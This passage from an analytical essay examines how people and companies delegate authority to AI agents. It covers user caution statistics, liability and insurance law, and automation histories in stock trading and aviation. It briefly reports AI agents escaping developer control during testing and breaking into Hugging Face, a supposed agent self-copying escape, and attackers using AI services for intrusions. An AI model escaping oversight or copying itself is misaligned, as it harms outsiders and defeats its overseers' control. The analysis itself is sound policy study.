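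The number of users matters as well as their caution. If each of 200 users independently has a 1% chance of granting an AI agent dangerous authority, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87%. To bring that down to 5%, each user's chance would have to fall to about one in 3,900.

Making the typical user more careful may do little if users differ. Suppose 190 of the 200 users are careful, each with a 0.1% chance of making a dangerous grant, and the other ten are careless, each with an 18% chance. The average is still about 1%, and the chance of at least one dangerous grant is about 89%. Making the careful users perfect would lower that only to 86%, while halving the careless users' risk would lower it to 68%.

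These figures are based on the assumption that people decide independently, but many accept whatever default the developer has set. If all 200 did so, there would be a 1% chance that all of them make the dangerous grant and a 99% chance that none does. Trouble would then be much less likely, but it would affect everyone.

A user who gives an AI system dangerous authority need not be reckless. The philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg described a problem they called the unilateralist's curse, in which several people can each take an action that affects everyone, and each sincerely judges whether it would do more good than harm. Because their judgements contain errors, the person with the most optimistic estimate acts.

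Suppose an action is harmful on balance, but each person has a 16% chance of mistaking it for a good one. If five people can each act alone, the chance that at least one of them will act is 58%, even though all five mean well. If a majority had to agree, the chance would be about 3%. Bostrom and his co-authors suggest that people in this position should defer to the group in some way. Competition makes that harder, because a company that waits for most of its rivals to agree may lose orders.

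A related idea from economics is the weakest-link good, a shared protection that is only as strong as its weakest part. In Jack Hirshleifer's example, the people of a low-lying island each build the stretch of sea wall on their own land. If 19 build three metres high and one builds only one metre, a two-metre flood covers the whole island. The careful neighbours have gained nothing from their extra two metres and may build less next time, but they also have a good reason to help the last neighbour raise his wall.

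### Who suffers from the mistake

The least cautious user matters to everyone else only if her mistakes harm other people. If 200 manufacturers each have an independent 1% chance of letting an AI agent pay a large forged bill, there is an 87% chance that at least one will lose money. On average two will, and the other 198 will be no worse off. But if one user could start a pandemic by carelessly giving an AI system authority, other users' caution would not protect them.

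Cotra asked Narayanan what he would do if a trial showed that AI could help random high-school students make smallpox. He said he would prefer to control other steps, such as the sale of the necessary materials. But he accepted that some kind of pause could be justified if the evidence was compelling and a pause would keep the capability from attackers.

Cyberattacks fall somewhere in between. Krebs on Security describes a hacker, apparently with little skill, who used commercial AI services to break into more than 600 security devices in at least 55 countries over five weeks. Amazon's cloud division, which reported the attacks, said he moved on to easier targets whenever he met strong defences. So, unlike the islanders, organisations that had protected themselves well were safer for it. But the hacker was the kind of early user Cotra had in mind, and a hospital's caution about its own AI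 agents would not have stopped him from using his. In April 2025 Narayanan thought cybersecurity was "in a pretty good place", but by September 2026 he and Kapoor had become more worried.

In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that a careless adopter could harm far more than itself in two ways. A company whose AI agent controlled almost every consumer device could do widespread damage before it went bankrupt, or an obscure organisation's AI agent could escape and copy itself. They treat the first case as a problem of concentrated power and the second as a speculative risk of misalignment. In the Hugging Face break-in, an AI agent harmed outsiders during its developer's own tests, but a catastrophic escape remains hypothetical.

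### How unevenly people delegate

If the least cautious users matter most, averages are a poor guide to the danger. Measurements of actual practice vary widely, even among users of the same product.

When Anthropic collected the data for *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Claude Code's default settings required the user to approve each action. People with fewer than 50 sessions turned on full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% among those who had reached 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for new users.

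Anthropic interprets this as a change from approving each step to watching and intervening. That is plausible, but people most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections. This shows that they were paying attention to the work, but not necessarily that they were watching for its dangers.

Anthropic also sampled nearly a million actions by AI agents that its customers had built on Claude. About 73% appeared to have a person involved in some way. Only 0.8% looked irreversible, but that is still nearly 8,000 actions. Claude made these ratings, and it couldn't see what safeguards customers had elsewhere in their systems.

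By August 2026, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started with permission checks bypassed, and users approved 97% of the permission requests they received, according to Anthropic. The company then made auto mode the default for individuals and teams on its standard plans. Large companies had to opt in at first, which gave their administrators time to review the change, so the new default first reached the users least likely to have an administrator.

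This may not have made them less safe. In an experiment Anthropic commissioned with 1,053 paid testers, people caught 13.6% of dangerous commands, while auto mode blocked 89%. But the testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful. Whichever method is safer, Anthropic changed normal practice for everyone who had never chosen a setting.

The survey by Wu and colleagues suggests that how much people delegate to AI depends more on the person than on the task. Developers rated how much autonomy they gave AI agents in 11 activities, including testing, planning and security. Differences between developers explained 27.6% of the variation in their ratings, while differences between activities explained only 2.1%. The developers who gave AI agents more autonomy did not use more safeguards.

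In the survey, 64% of the developers said they often approved at least one type of action without close review. This was true of 70% of those who knew of a security or privacy problem involving AI agents and 43% of those who reported none. Developers of safety-critical systems were also less careful than others about most types of action. The survey relied on volunteers' accounts of their own habits, and the researchers discarded about two thirds of the responses as unreliable, incomplete or ineligible, so the exact percentages may not hold more widely. Still, the results give little support to the idea that people become careful after hearing about accidents.

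Employers don't always even out differences in how cautiously people use AI. Engineers interviewed for *From Preventive to Reactive* (2026) had worked out their own limits for AI agents without formal guidance from their organisations. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), based on 18 interviews and a survey of 115 practitioners, found that how much scrutiny people applied depended partly on time pressure. Competition could therefore reduce scrutiny by adding to that pressure.

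Companies differ as much as individuals do in how much authority they give AI agents. In PYMNTS's *Companies Trust AI’s Advice but Not Its Actions* (2026), every wholesale company, 90% of retailers and 85% of construction companies restricted AI agents to looking things up. Yet in another survey, reported in Zorz's *AI agent permissions are outrunning security* (2026), 70% of organisations let AI agents act without human sign-off, and only 49% could audit every action. EconoTimes' *EY Survey Links Connected AI Controls With Reported Savings* describes a survey of 1,754 senior business and government leaders, 41% of whom said their organisations let AI agents make or approve material business decisions. Only 6% could monitor most or all of their agents, detect problems and recover from them.

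These figures aren't directly comparable, because a company whose AI agent answers routine emails unsupervised would count towards the 70% but not the 41%. Many organisations also seem to have delegated more than they are comfortable with. In a survey of 3,600 decision-makers, over half said their AI could act on its own, and 87% saw a gap in approval and control (Pogorelec, 2026, *87% say their AI controls need to work better*).

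Hobbyists usually have no administrator or auditor. According to Krebs on Security, Jamieson O'Reilly, a professional security tester, said he had found hundreds of OpenClaw control pages exposed to the internet. A stranger could use one to read the owner's passwords and send messages in the owner's name, which also put the owner's friends and colleagues at risk. O'Reilly considers widespread adoption "inevitable regardless of the security tradeoffs".

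### Whether caution can pay

Companies sometimes become more cautious even while their rivals are delegating authority to AI. *Share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes falls* (Plumb, 2026) reports two surveys of companies that use autonomous AI agents. In July 2026, 75% let agents change live software based on automated tests alone, or were preparing to within a year. In August, that share was 56%, and the share expecting to keep human approval had risen from 20% to 42%.

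The companies had reason to hesitate. Of those that test AI systems before release, 61% had seen one pass the tests and then fail in front of customers within the past year. The surveys drew on separate groups of volunteers, so such a large change in one month is probably partly due to who answered. But the decline also appeared among people with the final say on AI purchases, from 88% to 61%, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that no company can risk dropping out of the race.

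Caution can also attract customers. When Wu and colleagues asked developers what would make them grant AI agents more autonomy, 59% of the 175 usable answers mentioned limits on what the agent can do, a clear view of its actions, or a way to undo them. An AI company that offers better controls might therefore win customers from its competitors. EY, the consultancy behind the leaders' survey, found that organisations with connected controls were more likely to report larger savings, although well-managed organisations may be better at both. Customers who buy a safer AI agent may also delegate more to it, so the authority of AI systems can keep growing even when caution attracts customers.

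Narayanan and Kapoor argue that reckless adopters tend to fail, and cite self-driving cars as an example. Waymo deployed its cars conservatively and leads on safety. Cruise was more aggressive, lost its licence and fell behind. Uber had a notoriously lax safety culture and had to sell its self-driving unit. They believe safety contributed to Waymo's success. The comparison covers only four companies, including Tesla, whose outcome was still uncertain when they wrote. Cruise's setback also came from a regulator taking away its licence rather than from customers leaving.

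They concede that races to the bottom on safety have been common, from steamboats to meatpacking, and say these happened because companies could make other people bear the cost of accidents. In the example of the cautious company, if errors cost a delegating company 35 instead of 25, it earns 85. That is less than the 90 it would earn by staying cautious while every rival delegates, so no race begins. If it bears only 15 of the cost, it earns 105 and delegates even when nobody else has.

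Customers can punish a careless company by leaving, but only if they know which company to blame. Narayanan and Kapoor contrast transport, where people can usually trace a crash to a product, with social media, where researchers still dispute which harms the platforms caused. TikTok's success pushed its competitors to rely more on recommendation algorithms, and market forces did little to restrain them. AI agents that handle invoices could cause both kinds of harm. A supplier who is underpaid knows which customer is responsible, but if her confidential prices reach a competitor, she may never find out whose agent leaked them.

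## Law, liability and insurance as limits on delegation

Liability law is the main way to make companies pay for harm they do to others. For example, a supplier who can prove that a customer's AI agent underpaid her can sue, so the customer has to count her loss as a cost of its own. Insurance can turn that uncertain cost into a regular premium. A few rules also restrict delegation directly.

### Who answers for what software does

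Contract law addressed whether programs can make binding contracts long before anyone had an AI agent. The Minnesota Legislature's *325L.14 Automated Transactions* (2000), one state's version of a model act that nearly all American states have adopted, allows two companies' programs to form a contract even if no person knew about it or read the terms. A manufacturer therefore can't escape a deal just because its invoice agent made it without anyone's knowledge.

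The United Nations trade-law commission, UNCITRAL, has drafted a model law that covers unpredictable systems too. Unless the parties have agreed on another procedure, an automated system's action counts as the action of whoever uses the system for that purpose, and an unexpected outcome alone doesn't change this. An optional article gives the user some protection. If the invoice agent misplaces a decimal point and agrees to pay $4,800 for a $48 part, the supplier can't rely on that price, provided that the manufacturer couldn't reasonably have expected it and the supplier should have known as much. The model law has legal force only in countries that enact it.

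Companies are also responsible for what their software tells customers. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, an early case that a Canadian tribunal decided in 2024, the airline's chatbot had told Jake Moffatt that he could claim a bereavement fare after his trip, but another page of the website said he couldn't. Air Canada argued, in effect, that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" and found that the airline hadn't taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate.

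The well-known ruling in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* left open how much chatbot testing counts as reasonable care, because the airline gave no evidence about its chatbot (Sookman, 2024). Sookman adds that the chatbot reportedly didn't use AI. American courts had reached similar results for ordinary software decades earlier. In 1972, for example, one held an insurer to a policy renewal made by its computer.

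California has since barred the kind of argument Air Canada made. Under *Civil Code section 1714.46*, in force since January 2026, a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system can't argue in its defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously. It can still dispute what caused the harm, argue that the harm was unforeseeable, or blame another company.

### When an AI agent exceeds its instructions

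The law on people who act for others relies partly on making them pay when they exceed their authority. According to *AI Agents and the Law* (2025), a human agent who spends $50 more than he was authorized to spend may have to pay the $50 himself. An AI agent has no money, so the principal, the seller or the developer must bear the loss.

Who pays may depend on what the principal seemed to permit. Frankfurt Kurnit's *Agentic AI Part II*, a law firm's analysis, suggests that a user could give an AI agent authority through its settings, or by repeatedly letting it do something without intervening. If the manufacturer lets its invoice agent accept late-payment surcharges for a year, a court might conclude that it had authorised them, so neglect can increase an agent's legal authority as well as its real authority. Stanford Law School's *From Fine Print to Machine Code* (2025) notes that suppliers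 can't see the agent's instructions, so they may also be able to rely on the authority it appears to have. A private rule against surcharges might then give the manufacturer no protection.

Courts have only begun to consider such agents. In August 2026 a federal appeals court treated Perplexity's shopping agent as a tool of its user, in a dispute with Amazon over access to Amazon's website. Forkast's *The 9th Circuit's browser analogy leaves a liability vacuum* presents the ruling as making users liable, but the court was deciding access, not who pays for a bad purchase. The court also acknowledged that the legal treatment of AI agents "will doubtless change".

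It is also unsettled whether a company should pay for harm only if it was careless, or be strictly liable, meaning it pays however careful it was. Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026), in *Law at the Speed of AI*, warn that strict liability could deter companies from using AI agents at all unless they have a practical way to manage and insure the risk. They propose a registry that would link every AI agent to a responsible person, which gives them an interest in stressing the gaps in existing law. By contrast, the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an industry-led legal group, concluded that English law can largely handle AI harms without a special regime, according to SCL's *UKJT says English law already has the tools to address AI harms* (2026).

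The European Union has chosen strict liability for defective products. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) explains that member states must apply a revised directive by December 2026. Under the directive, software counts as a product, and its producer is liable even for defects that arise as the system learns. If the producer withholds technical evidence that a court has ordered, the court presumes a defect. This should help victims who can't examine how the system works. But the directive compensates individuals for harms such as injury and damaged property, so a company can't use it to recover an unpaid invoice. The European Commission has withdrawn a separate proposal on AI liability.

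Liability can also encourage delegation. The English taskforce's statement covers possible negligence for *not* using AI, according to 5RB's *Liability for AI harms legal statement published*. For example, a hospital might have to defend itself in court for refusing to use an AI system that found tumours doctors often missed.

### How much review liability buys

If the invoice agent gets 0.2% of payments wrong, a clerk's $2 review pays for itself only on invoices where an error would cost the manufacturer more than $1,250. If suppliers bear half of every loss, the manufacturer reviews only invoices where an error would cause a total loss of more than $2,500. Suppose the total loss from an error would exceed $2,500 on 600 of its 10,000 monthly invoices and $1,250 on 1,500 of them. Making the manufacturer pay the suppliers' half would then add 900 reviews a month.

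That result holds only if every supplier finds the error and recovers her money. If only one claim in ten succeeds, the manufacturer expects to bear 55% of the total loss, and the cut-off falls only from $2,500 to about $2,270. Most of the extra reviews would probably disappear. A rule that helps victims trace errors, such as a duty to keep and disclose logs, could therefore matter as much as the rule on who is liable.

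### California's suit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026 California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in and its testing practices. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* rejects talk of "rogue" AI and calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". It alleges that OpenAI deliberately left safeguards off models it knew to be dangerous, tested them in a flawed environment, and missed or ignored signs that AI agents had escaped. OpenAI learned of the attack days later, from Hugging Face. The state also says the company has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

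An OpenAI spokesman replied that the suit seems to single out the company over a problem that every major AI lab has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He said OpenAI had published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards.

The state relies on general laws against unfair business practices and public nuisances. It wants a court to order changes, make OpenAI give up any profits from the alleged violations, and impose a penalty of $2,500 per violation on each of two OpenAI entities. If the court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each entity, the penalties would total $400,000, which would hardly deter a company of OpenAI's size. The court could count many more violations if, for instance, it found that OpenAI had misled many customers. A binding order about how OpenAI tests its models would probably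 affect its conduct more than the penalties.

OpenAI has changed some of its practices, but not solely because of the suit. Xinhua lists more isolated test environments, tighter internet restrictions and additional monitoring. OpenAI appears to have announced these changes with its report of 26 August, before the attorney general opened his investigation in September. The break-in and the public reaction to it are more likely causes, although fear of a lawsuit may have contributed.

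Kapoor and Narayanan want policymakers to make clear that AI companies are liable for what their agents do. Their wider argument relies on companies having good reasons to control their systems, and this proposal shows that they don't expect the market alone to supply enough of those reasons.

### What insurers exclude

Until recently, ordinary business policies often covered losses involving AI because they didn't mention it. Insurers call this "silent AI". In January 2026 the organisation that drafts standard American policy forms introduced optional clauses that end this coverage. The broadest clause, CG 40 47, excludes generative AI from general liability insurance, which pays when a company's work or products injure someone or damage property (Lyons, 2026, *Arising Out of AI?*).

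Lyons explains that AI can turn an isolated error into thousands of identical claims. If a badly adjusted vision system on a production line passes a run of defective parts, the insurer faces a claim for each one. Insurers also have little history from which to estimate the risk. They faced a similar problem with hacking about 20 years ago, which they first excluded from coverage and later insured under separate policies.

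Rosanes (2026), in *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies*, reports that by April 2026 five large insurers, including Chubb, Travelers and AIG, had filed to use the new clauses or their own equivalents. By mid-year, a review of state filings had found 2,369 such exclusions in force across 49 states. Despite the article's title, these are regulatory records, so they don't show how many customers have lost cover. An insurance lawyer quoted by Jergler (2026), in *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*, thought in August that wider use would probably follow.

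An exclusion should make a company more careful if the company knows about it, because the company has to pay for the harm itself. Lucas (2026) reports in *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI* that exclusions are spreading to professional liability policies too, and that most customers haven't checked their cover. A finance director who wrongly believes that an insurer will pay has no new reason to limit an AI agent.

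The standard exclusion also applies regardless of how a company uses AI, so a company that reviews every output loses the same cover as one that reviews nothing. Insurers would influence delegation more if they charged companies with good controls less. For instance, an insurer might charge $30,000 a year to cover the invoice agent's mistakes, but only $12,000 if the bank caps its payments and a clerk controls the supplier list. The manufacturer would then save $18,000 a year by accepting those limits, even if it had never had an accident.

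Such insurance has barely begun. *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* (Rosanes, 2026) reports that in August 2026 state-licensed insurers offered no product to replace the excluded cover. *AI exclusions are spreading* (Insurance Business, 2026) describes a start-up called Harbor, which wants to monitor all of a customer's AI agents, block bad actions, and insure the remaining risk with its own money. Harbor has raised $10 million. If 100 customers used the same faulty model and each lost $150,000, their claims would total $15 million, so Harbor would need other insurers to share the risk.

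### Rules about delegation itself

Some laws limit delegation before any harm occurs. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation restricts fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly serious effects on a person, such as refusing them a loan. Where a company relies on a contract or the person's consent to make such a decision, the person can demand human intervention and contest the result. In the SCHUFA case, the EU's highest court held that the article also covers a credit score that lenders rely on heavily.

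Because of the word "alone", companies may try to avoid the rule by having an employee approve every decision. European regulators say in their guidance that token involvement doesn't count and that the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision. But an employee can have both and still approve everything she sees, so the share of planted errors she catches would be far better evidence of real review than her signature.

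A signature can also shift blame to the person who signs. If the manufacturer's finance manager approves a forged invoice, her name is on the payment, even if she had less than a minute to check it. The company may discipline her and leave the AI agent's permissions unchanged. Blaming her won't normally protect the company from a lawsuit, because employers are usually liable to outsiders for their employees' mistakes. But it can hide the cause of the mistake from the directors, who can change how much the company delegates.

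Other recent rules apply to AI developers. On 3 December 2026 the White House said that six companies, among them OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, as Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, a month after the companies have to choose their auditors. These deadlines implement the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments from September. The accord does not address how much authority a manufacturer gives its invoice agent.

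THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026) reports that Microsoft's draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct requires the company's models to accept shutdown and to fail at a task rather than work around a rule. When Microsoft published the draft in September, it wasn't yet using the code in training, but it planned for a revised version to guide development from 2027. Even then, a written requirement won't prove that a model complies, so a customer would still want a way to cut off the model's access from outside.

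### Large harms and slow courts

Liability deters a company only up to the amount it can pay. Suppose a company with assets of $20 million runs an AI agent that has a one-in-10,000 chance each year of causing $2 billion of harm. The expected harm is $200,000 a year, but the company can lose only what it owns, so its expected loss is $2,000 a year. It won't spend $50,000 a year on a safeguard that would remove the risk, although society as a whole would gain. Compulsory insurance could narrow this gap, but insurers are currently trying to avoid even much smaller AI losses. No payment compensates people who have died. For harms on this scale, limits have to apply before the company delegates authority to the agent.

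Courts also work slowly. Blycha and colleagues complain that courts answer questions about AI agents only after something has happened, and may struggle to trace an action to a responsible person. California sued within four months of the break-in, which is quick for a case of this kind, but a judgment could take years, during which developers will replace the models involved several times. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues argue that regulation, too, often arrives after design choices have had effects that are hard to undo.

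So far, insurers have changed their behaviour most clearly, by rewriting their own contracts. There is much less evidence that companies using AI agents have responded by delegating less. These companies have long been answerable for their software, yet many now let AI agents act without approval. Liability may still have some effect, since they might have delegated even more without it. The accord's auditors and Microsoft's shutdown rule are still promises, but the accord has a deadline of 31 December, and outsiders can check whether it is met.

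## How automated systems gained authority in finance, aviation and credit

Stock exchanges, airlines and lenders began delegating decisions to automated systems decades before AI agents existed. Their histories are long enough to show whether delegation keeps growing, what stops it, and who ends up in charge. Most of the systems were simple by today's standards, and some did little more than compare a number with a threshold.

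### How the New York Stock Exchange gave up manual trading

In the early 1970s, brokers sent New York Stock Exchange orders to the trading floor, where a specialist, the exchange member responsible for that stock, matched buyers with sellers. According to *Transformation & Regulation*, a history of share trading from the US Securities and Exchange Commission Historical Society, the exchange began routing small orders to specialists automatically in 1976. A new version of the system in 1984 took orders of up to 2,000 shares, and 15 years later it handled 90% of the exchange's volume.

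The specialists were among the New York Stock Exchange's owners. They welcomed machines that brought them orders, but not ones that could execute trades without them. When the exchange joined an electronic network with its regional rivals in 1978, a teletype machine printed the orders for a specialist to handle. Bill Lupien, who had suggested the link, recalled that the exchange could have automated fully but "didn't want to". Its chairman said in 1980 that the exchange respected "the crucial importance of human judgment" in its use of technology. By the early 1990s, the specialist's part in many trades was to press a button.

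That human step survived for 30 years because the people who performed it owned the exchange, and it ended when customers could easily trade elsewhere. In 2005 the average trade in New York took 14 seconds, while trades on electronic markets took a second or less. Catherine Kinney, the exchange's president at the time, told the SEC Historical Society that specialists could never have handled the volume needed to compete.

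Regulation also pushed exchanges toward automation. Under an older rule, markets could not simply trade at a worse price than the best one displayed on any exchange, even if a person there had to respond to the order by hand. The SEC removed this protection from manual quotations in 2005, according to its *Concept Release on Equity Market Structure* (2010). The New York Stock Exchange offered fully automated access to its quotations from October 2006. Between January 2005 and October 2009, its average time to execute a small order fell from 10.1 seconds to 0.7, and its share of trading in its own listed stocks fell from 79.1% to 25.1%. Slow human traders can't explain the whole loss, since the exchange had been automated for three years by the end of that period. But its managers believed they had no choice, much like Cotra's chief executives "on paper".

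### The crash of 1987 and the limits that followed

Meanwhile, investors were automating the decisions behind their orders. In the 1980s, large institutions used computers to trade whole baskets of shares at once, which became known as program trading. One common strategy, index arbitrage, profited from small gaps between the price of a stock-index future and the prices of the shares in the index. Another, portfolio insurance, used a formula to sell more as the market fell.

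On 19 October 1987 the Dow Jones index fell 22.6%. The SEC's chairman, Ruder (1988), testified that at least 89.3 million shares were sold that day through trading programs. He considered large, rapid sales by institutions a significant factor in the crash, though not its only cause. WatersTechnology's *Trading Technology At The Crossroads* reported at the time that the New York Stock Exchange had asked its members to stop using its order-routing system for index arbitrage until further notice.

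Two lasting limits followed in 1988. The collar applied only to index arbitrage. Once the Dow had moved 50 points in a day, index arbitrageurs could no longer sell at a falling price or buy at a rising one. The circuit breaker halts all trading when the market falls far enough, whether people or programs are selling.

The collar took effect nine times in 1993 and 366 times in 1998, according to the SEC's *Notice of Filing and Immediate Effectiveness of Proposed Rule Change* (2007). Markets had become more volatile, but the 50-point limit had also become stricter as the index rose, because 50 points is 2.5% of an index at 2,000 and less than 0.6% of one at 9,000. The exchange replaced the 50 points with a 2% threshold in 1999 and abolished the collar in 2007, arguing that the rule neither calmed nor disturbed markets and singled out one strategy among many.

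The circuit breaker has lasted, though the exchanges have had to keep adjusting it.

| Rules from | Fall that halts trading | What prompted the change |
|---|---|---|
| 1988 | 250 or 400 points (then 12% and 19%) | The crash of October 1987 |
| 1997 | 350 or 550 points (then about 5.4% and 8.5%) | Years of rising share prices |
| 1998 | 10%, 20% or 30% | The first halt, in October 1997, after a fall of only 4.54% |
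| 2012 | 7%, 13% or 20% | A fall of about 9% in May 2010 that caused no halt |

These dates and levels come from the *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021). The 2012 levels were first seriously tested in March 2020, when fear of the pandemic led to trading halts on four days, once just a second after the market opened. The working group concluded that the halts calmed trading and did no harm. Its members came from the exchanges and large trading firms, so they were judging a system they helped to run. But they also showed that every share in the index was trading again within 15 minutes of the end of each halt. The SEC made the rules permanent in 2022.

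### The Flash Crash

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, the market fell sharply without triggering a trading halt. A large investor was using an algorithm to sell futures on the S&P 500 share index. MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010) summarises the official report, which found that the algorithm was set to sell 9% of recent trading volume "without regard to price or time". A person selling the same contracts would probably have slowed down as the price collapsed, but the investor had delegated the sale to an algorithm that did not make that judgement.

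Trading volume was a poor guide to how much selling the market could absorb. High-speed trading firms passed 27,000 contracts among themselves in 14 seconds, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*. A seller aiming for 9% of that volume would offer another 2,430 contracts, even if no new buyer had entered the market.

The Dow fell by almost 1,000 points before recovering most of the loss. Some shares traded at a penny and others at $100,000. The exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades at prices over 60% away from those shortly before, but many other bad trades remained valid. The market-wide circuit breaker required a 10% fall, so it never operated. A separate mechanism at the futures exchange paused trading in the S&P contract for five seconds. Share prices rebounded within minutes.

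Researchers still disagree about how much the selling algorithm contributed. Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues found in *The flash crash* (2017) that the most active high-speed traders did not change their trading pattern when prices fell. That makes them less likely to have started the crash, but it also suggests that their programs traded in an emergency much as they did in normal conditions.

Regulators let algorithms keep trading but added limits. They banned the absurd placeholder quotes that had produced the penny trades, and introduced trading pauses for individual shares. Moving price bands later replaced those pauses (Moise and Flaherty, 2017). In November 2010 the SEC also adopted a rule, proposed in January before the crash, requiring brokers to have automatic controls that stop mistaken orders, and orders beyond a preset financial limit, before they reach the market.

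### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital, a broker that handled about a tenth of American share trading, was subject to this rule when its software failed on 1 August 2012. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes the failure.

Knight had written new code for the program that split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to market. A technician copied the code to only seven of the eight servers. The eighth still held an old function that Knight had stopped using in 2003, and the new code reused the signal that had once switched it on. The old function should have stopped once it had filled an order, but in 2005 Knight had moved the part that counted completed shares and did not retest the function.

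When the market opened, Knight's eighth server received orders and sent them out over and over. In about 45 minutes, Knight turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades in 154 stocks and lost more than $460 million.

People had several chances to prevent this. Before the market opened, Knight's systems sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the old function, but nobody acted on them. Senior employees then saw a huge position building up in one account, but they had no procedure for disconnecting the program, so technicians tried to repair it while it was still trading. They removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, which made those servers behave like the faulty one.

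Knight Capital's account had a $2 million limit, but no software enforced it. The firm built up positions of about $6.65 billion in about 45 minutes. At an even pace, that is nearly $2.5 million a second, so an automatic stop at the limit would have halted the program in about one second.

Knight's managers had reviewed the company's controls and judged that these satisfied the SEC's rule. They had checked that the existing controls worked, but had not asked what would happen if the order program went wrong. Nine months before the failure, a different Knight system had used test data by mistake and lost nearly $7.5 million, and the company had fixed only that fault. The rule therefore did not prevent Knight's failure, but it gave the SEC grounds to act against the company.

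Algorithms have kept their authority over share trading. The SEC's *Staff Report on Algorithmic Trading in U.S. Capital Markets* (2020) concluded that they had improved trading in normal conditions, but that some kinds may make periods of stress worse. The old specialists are now market makers with far less influence. People rarely decide on individual trades. Trading firms decide what the algorithms do, and exchanges and regulators decide when everyone must stop trading.

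### From autopilot to automatic landing

In 1914 Lawrence Sperry demonstrated a gyroscopic stabiliser that kept an aeroplane level while he held his hands in the air. For decades afterwards, autopilots mostly held the height and heading the pilot had chosen, and the pilot took over for anything difficult.

Automating landings in fog was difficult but valuable, because airlines lost money whenever bad weather closed an airport. In June 1965 a British Trident airliner made the first automatic touchdown with fare-paying passengers, at London's Heathrow Airport. British regulators wanted the system to cause no more than one fatal accident in 10 million landings. Nobody could show this through test landings alone, since reaching 95% confidence would take about 30 million landings without an accident.

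The Trident's designers used three separate control channels, so that two could outvote a faulty one. If each channel fails once in 10,000 landings and the failures are independent, two or more channels fail together about three times in 100 million landings, which meets the target. Engineers could test each part often enough to estimate its failure rate, then calculate the failure rate of the whole system. This calculation requires the failures to be independent, which is hard to establish and is not true of copies of one AI model.

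The Airbus A320, which entered service in 1988, has computers that enforce a flight envelope, the range of speeds, angles and forces within which the aircraft can fly safely. In normal operation, a pilot who pulls the stick all the way back gets the steepest safe climb and can't stall the aircraft. Boeing's 777 resists a dangerous command but lets the pilot overcome the resistance by pulling harder. Both companies had the same technology, so whether the pilot had the final say depended on a design decision rather than on what the computers could do.

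A flight computer that can overrule a pilot may do so by mistake. In 2008 the computers on a Qantas Airbus A330 twice pitched the aircraft sharply downwards because one of its units supplied false data, and more than 100 people were injured. Airbus corrected the software but kept the protections that allow the computers to overrule pilots.

### Überlingen and the rule on who to obey

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian Tupolev airliner and a Boeing 757 cargo plane were approaching each other at 36,000 feet over southern Germany. Each carried a collision-avoidance system called TCAS. When two aircraft get too close, their systems coordinate by exchanging signals, then command one crew to climb and the other to descend.

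The controller noticed the danger late and told the Tupolev to descend. Seconds later, the plane's collision-avoidance system (TCAS) issued an instruction to climb. *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), from Germany's air accident investigation agency, the BFU, quotes the cockpit recording, in which one crew member pointed out that the system "says 'climb'" and another replied that the controller "is guiding us down". The Tupolev's crew descended, and so did the Boeing's crew, who were following their own TCAS. The aircraft collided at 34,890 feet, and all 71 people on board the two planes died.

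The collision might have been avoided if both crews had followed the same source of instructions, whether the controller or TCAS. The controller had not told the Boeing to change height, and if it had stayed at 36,000 feet, the Tupolev would have passed about 1,100 feet below it. If both crews had obeyed TCAS, one plane would have climbed while the other descended. They collided because the Boeing's crew followed TCAS and the Tupolev's crew followed the controller. Each crew made a defensible choice without knowing what the other had chosen.

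International procedures were ambiguous about which instruction took priority, and national regulators and manufacturers interpreted them differently, according to FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism*. The investigators also criticised the Swiss air traffic company, which had for years let one controller work alone at night while the other rested, according to the Aviation Safety Network.

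The investigators recommended that pilots follow TCAS even when a controller tells them to do the opposite, and the International Civil Aviation Organization made this an explicit rule in 2003. Controllers must now not try to redirect an aircraft that is following TCAS until its crew reports that the conflict is over. TCAS therefore gained formal authority after an accident in which people had overridden it. Delegation has since gone further, and some Airbus aircraft can fly the avoidance manoeuvre on autopilot.

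This was probably the right decision, because TCAS has one narrow task, updates faster than a controller's radar, and coordinates both aircraft. It also holds its authority for less than a minute at a time, and a pilot may still refuse a command that would endanger the aircraft.

### The 737 MAX

Boeing added a system called MCAS to its 737 MAX so that the aircraft would handle like older 737s, which spared airlines expensive retraining. When a sensor indicated that the nose was too high, MCAS tilted the horizontal tail to push the nose down.

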